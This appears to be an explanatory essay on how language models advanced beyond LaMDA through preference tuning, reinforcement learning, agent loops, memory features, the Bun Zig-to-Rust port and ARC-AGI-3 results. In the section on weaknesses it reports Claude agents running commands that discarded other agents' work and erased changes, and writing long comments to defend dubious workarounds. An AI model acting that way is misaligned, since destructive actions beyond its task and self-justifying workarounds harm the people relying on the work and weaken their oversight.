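Developers also increased the total computation used in training. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, more than thirty times as many as training LaMDA. All of these changes were scaling, with a modest adjustment for better balance.

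In March 2026, the newest models still did poorly on Chollet's original 2019 grid puzzles if they relied on pre-training alone, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The paper is by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded.

### Tuning on instructions and preferences

LaMDA's developers used ratings mainly to choose among replies the model had already written, and to select good dialogue for further training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used people's preferences to change how GPT-3 wrote in the first place. They first fine-tuned it on answers that people had written to users' requests. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. If r is the score that the reward model gives an answer, the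 predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A lead of 2 points means a probability of 88%. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 to write answers that scored highly, and penalised it for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

People preferred the tuned model's answers 85% of the time over those of the original GPT-3, although both models had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original. Tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3.

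Tuning on human feedback is the clearest case of tweaking on the list. LaMDA's results had already shown that tuning could improve a model more than making it larger. Tuning GPT-3 on human feedback made it much more useful but taught it little. The tuned models did worse than the original GPT-3 on some standard tests until the researchers mixed ordinary pre-training text back in.

### Rewards for correct answers

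People's preferences are a poor guide when a wrong answer looks convincing, but a computer can check the results of many problems in mathematics and programming. In reinforcement learning on such problems, the model makes several attempts at each one, a program marks them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If attempt i gets reward r_i, the strength of the adjustment is

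A_i = (r_i − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose one of four attempts is correct and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, which can fairly be described as having the ability "in a minimal form".

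DeepSeek applied this to a pre-trained model without first showing it worked solutions. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the model's single-try score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, its written reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began going back to check its steps. No one had written examples to teach it these habits, though pre-training text includes many examples of people checking their work.

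Reinforcement learning is a new ingredient by the rule above, because the model learns from the results of its own attempts. LaMDA learned only from what people had written and how they rated its replies. But there is evidence that reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities the model already had. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that when both were given hundreds of attempts per problem, pre-trained models solved more problems than the versions trained by reinforcement. On that account, the training makes rare successes dependable. LaMDA's network had room for such a gain in programming, since it solved about 60% of the MBPP problems when given 80 tries at each, but a single try was right only about 17% of the time.

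*ProRL*, a study by Nvidia researchers the same year, found contrary evidence. After much longer reinforcement training, a model solved some problems that its pre-trained version never solved, no matter how many attempts it was given.

The underlying network matters too. When DeepSeek gave similar training to a 32-billion-parameter model, the model scored only 47% on the same competition. No one appears to have published an attempt to train LaMDA's network this way, so nobody knows how well it would have done.

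### Tools and agents

LaMDA already used its tools in a loop, sending queries until it produced an answer. Thoppilan and colleagues limited the number of queries, to four in their published example. The model had learned the procedure from crowdworkers who looked up its claims and corrected them.

A modern agent works in much the same way, but it can also open and change files, run programs and read the error messages, and it can keep working for hours or days. LaMDA could not run the code it wrote. If it could have, the missing C++ function would have produced an error at once, and a single test would have exposed the swapped letters in its string reversal.

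John Yang and colleagues at Princeton isolated the effect of this loop in *SWE-agent* (2024). They gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 real bugs from open-source Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix would pass. When the model saw the relevant files and had to write the fix in one go, it fixed 2.7% of the bugs. With an ordinary command line, where it could read files and run code, it fixed 11%. With commands the researchers designed for a language model, such as an editor that rejects invalid code, it fixed 18%.

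All three cases used the same network, so the gain came entirely from what surrounded it. The loop is therefore an adjustment, one that LaMDA's developers had begun. It has since become harder to distinguish from reinforcement, because developers now train models on tasks that the models can complete only by using tools.

### Longer contexts and external memory

A model that works for days produces far more text than fits in its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Developers have lengthened the window and also let models keep notes in files or replace old text with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction.

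OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much this matters. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games. Its official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old text instead of dropping it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

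OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, and it reported the combined effect of the two changes. According to The Decoder, the test's makers replied that they leave out such company-specific settings to keep the comparison between models fair. Both sides have a point, since the official version compares models under equal conditions, while OpenAI's is closer to how people use them. The result bears on the forecast about LaMDA because it suggests that much apparent stupidity can come from poor record-keeping. A longer window counts as scale and a summary as an adjustment, but neither changes the network's parameters.

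### From a reversed string to half a million lines

In May 2026, AI agents translated all of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, about a hundred thousand times the length of LaMDA's string-reversing function. One engineer, Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, directed the work, which took 11 days.

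Rust appealed to Sumner because its compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been making Bun crash. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and had it write the conclusions down as a guide (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Other agents worked out when each piece of memory could safely be released. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448.

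At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. One copy translated a file, and two others checked it for mistakes. These reviewers saw only the changed code, without the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught one passage that released memory while another part of the program was still using it. Like LaMDA's faulty swap, the passage looked plausible, and it had compiled.

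The agents then worked through the compiler's errors and Bun's own tests, which contain more than a million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms. He puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

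The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the condition inside an `assert`, but Rust skips the condition inside a `debug_assert!` in the version that users get, so any useful work in that condition isn't done.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, and he used a model that the company had not yet released. But Willison (2026), an independent programmer, examined his own copy of Anthropic's Claude Code and found evidence that it was running on the Rust version.

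The size of the port slightly exaggerates how far models had advanced since LaMDA. The Zig code specified exactly what the new program had to do, and the agents could use the tests to find their mistakes. Few large projects start with both. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and corrected the procedure when it went wrong. Even so, the port needed a far better predictor than LaMDA as well as the loop around it. No amount of checking would have got LaMDA through the job, because it wrote faulty solutions to textbook exercises and had no way to keep track of 1,448 files.

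### Games without instructions

Translating a program relies heavily on knowledge from training. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a system learns when such knowledge is of little help. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at least six levels. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They checked that a program pressing keys at random for a million moves could not get past any level after the introductory one.

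The score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. The ARC Prize Foundation often says that humans can solve every game, which in its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* means that at least two people beat each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard software | With its maker's memory features |
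| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Leading models | Under 1% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the public games |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 100% appears in ARC Prize's *Results*. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the foundation's figures for the November model.

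The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that OpenAI announced the higher September score without the lower one. A harness is the software around a model that determines its tools and memory. The headline goes too far, because the score on the standard software rose by 55 points from July to September while that software stayed the same, and only a better model can explain that. The memory features account for the remaining 37 points.

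The memory features also made deliberate reasoning almost unnecessary. On the standard software, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning setting at "none" and 62.7% at the maximum. With the memory features, it scored 96.7% and 98.6% at the same settings. Other models seem to benefit too. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports 99.95% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with an official score of 30.16%, though the two scores may be for different sets of games.

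GPT-6 Astra kept its notes in a shorthand it made up as it went along. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in the right order. With the memory features on, it needed fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of the levels. The foundation had expected even a model that solved the games to need more exploration than a person.

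Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the notes "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. The notes do look like such models. But many advocates of symbolic AI had expected that these would require a separately built component, whereas the language model wrote the notes as ordinary text.

The score of 100% is based on the number of moves within a game and leaves out what the model learned beforehand, so it doesn't measure intelligence by Chollet's own formula, which divides by prior knowledge and experience. Developers may also have trained on similar games. The foundation suspects this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 used their numbering of the colours in its reasoning although the prompt didn't include it. The foundation does not regard GPT-6 Astra as generally intelligent,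 since the games are small, closed worlds with fixed rules.

The ability is also far from universal. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November 2026, solved 81.7% of the foundation's second set of grid puzzles but scored 2.55% on the games.

### What the models of late 2026 still do badly

GPT-6.2 Astra had a poor reception in the same week that it completed ARC-AGI-3. Mowshowitz describes it as very intelligent but very unwise, because it solves extremely hard problems and then misjudges what the user wanted. 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the developer Theo Browne called the model OpenAI's worst release ever. He has been trying to get models to rewrite TypeScript, a large programming tool, in Rust, and a test of the new model, apparently on that project, ran for seven days without progress. Browne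 also praised the model for finding faults that others miss and for some original solutions.

The task sounds much like the Bun port. Sumner's guide, reviewers and supervision may explain as much of the difference in results as luck or a better model. Whatever the explanation, success on one huge task is a poor predictor of success on the next.

*ARC-AGI-3* attributes such unevenness to how models are trained. They are strong where pre-training covered the subject well and a program can check the answers, because reinforcement learning needs both. In the Poggio Lab interview, Agüera y Arcas objected that people are uneven too, and compared humans and models to two keys whose teeth don't match. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats a single silly mistake as decisive, but it doesn't help a user who can't tell in advance where the gaps are.

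Research judgement is a good test of the explanation, because no program can check whether an idea is worth pursuing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked them to choose the better one in each pair. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

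Yet GPT-6.2 Astra came first on TasteVal, another test of research taste. Mowshowitz thinks TasteVal may instead measure how well models design experiments, and some of its answers may have leaked. The two tests suggest that models are better at planning a study than choosing one, but both are too weak to establish this.

The third weakness is that models don't keep what they learn on the job. Two minutes into the main translation of Bun, one copy of Claude ran a command that set aside other copies' unfinished work, and another ran one that erased changes. Sumner had the instructions rewritten to forbid such commands. Later, the agents started writing long comments to defend dubious workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

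The agents responded well to correction, but the lessons were stored in their instruction files rather than in the network. A fresh copy without those files would presumably make the same mistakes. Longer conversations don't solve this either. Agüera y Arcas mentioned recent research in which a model's first answer to one long, detailed prompt was sometimes far better than the result of a long exchange.

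### Scale and tweaking, or missing pieces

Much of LaMDA's method survived. The leading models are still trained first to predict text, and Agüera y Arcas doubts that any of them has the explicit internal feedback loops that many researchers once thought essential. Their tools return text, and they write their notes and even their models of unfamiliar games as text. Reinforcement learning works only if the pre-trained model sometimes succeeds, and it works better on a stronger model. Someone who heard in 2021 that a descendant of LaMDA would translate half a million lines of code would probably have expected a more radical redesign.

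The argument that the early models were missing pieces rests on how models perform without the later additions. The foundation's paper calls reasoning at the time of use "the key innovation", because pre-trained models had failed its puzzles for years, even as they grew enormously. GPT-4 Turbo fixed about seven times as many faults when it could act and see the results. A model that learns from whether its program runs has a source of knowledge that no amount of human text or ratings could fully replace.

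On this evidence, the forecast was right that no wholly different kind of network was necessary, but wrong that scale alone would be enough. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is the hardest addition to describe as "tweaking", since LaMDA had nothing like it and so much of the later progress in mathematics and programming depends on it. Outsiders cannot tell how much it contributed to the models of late 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" together, with no figures for each.
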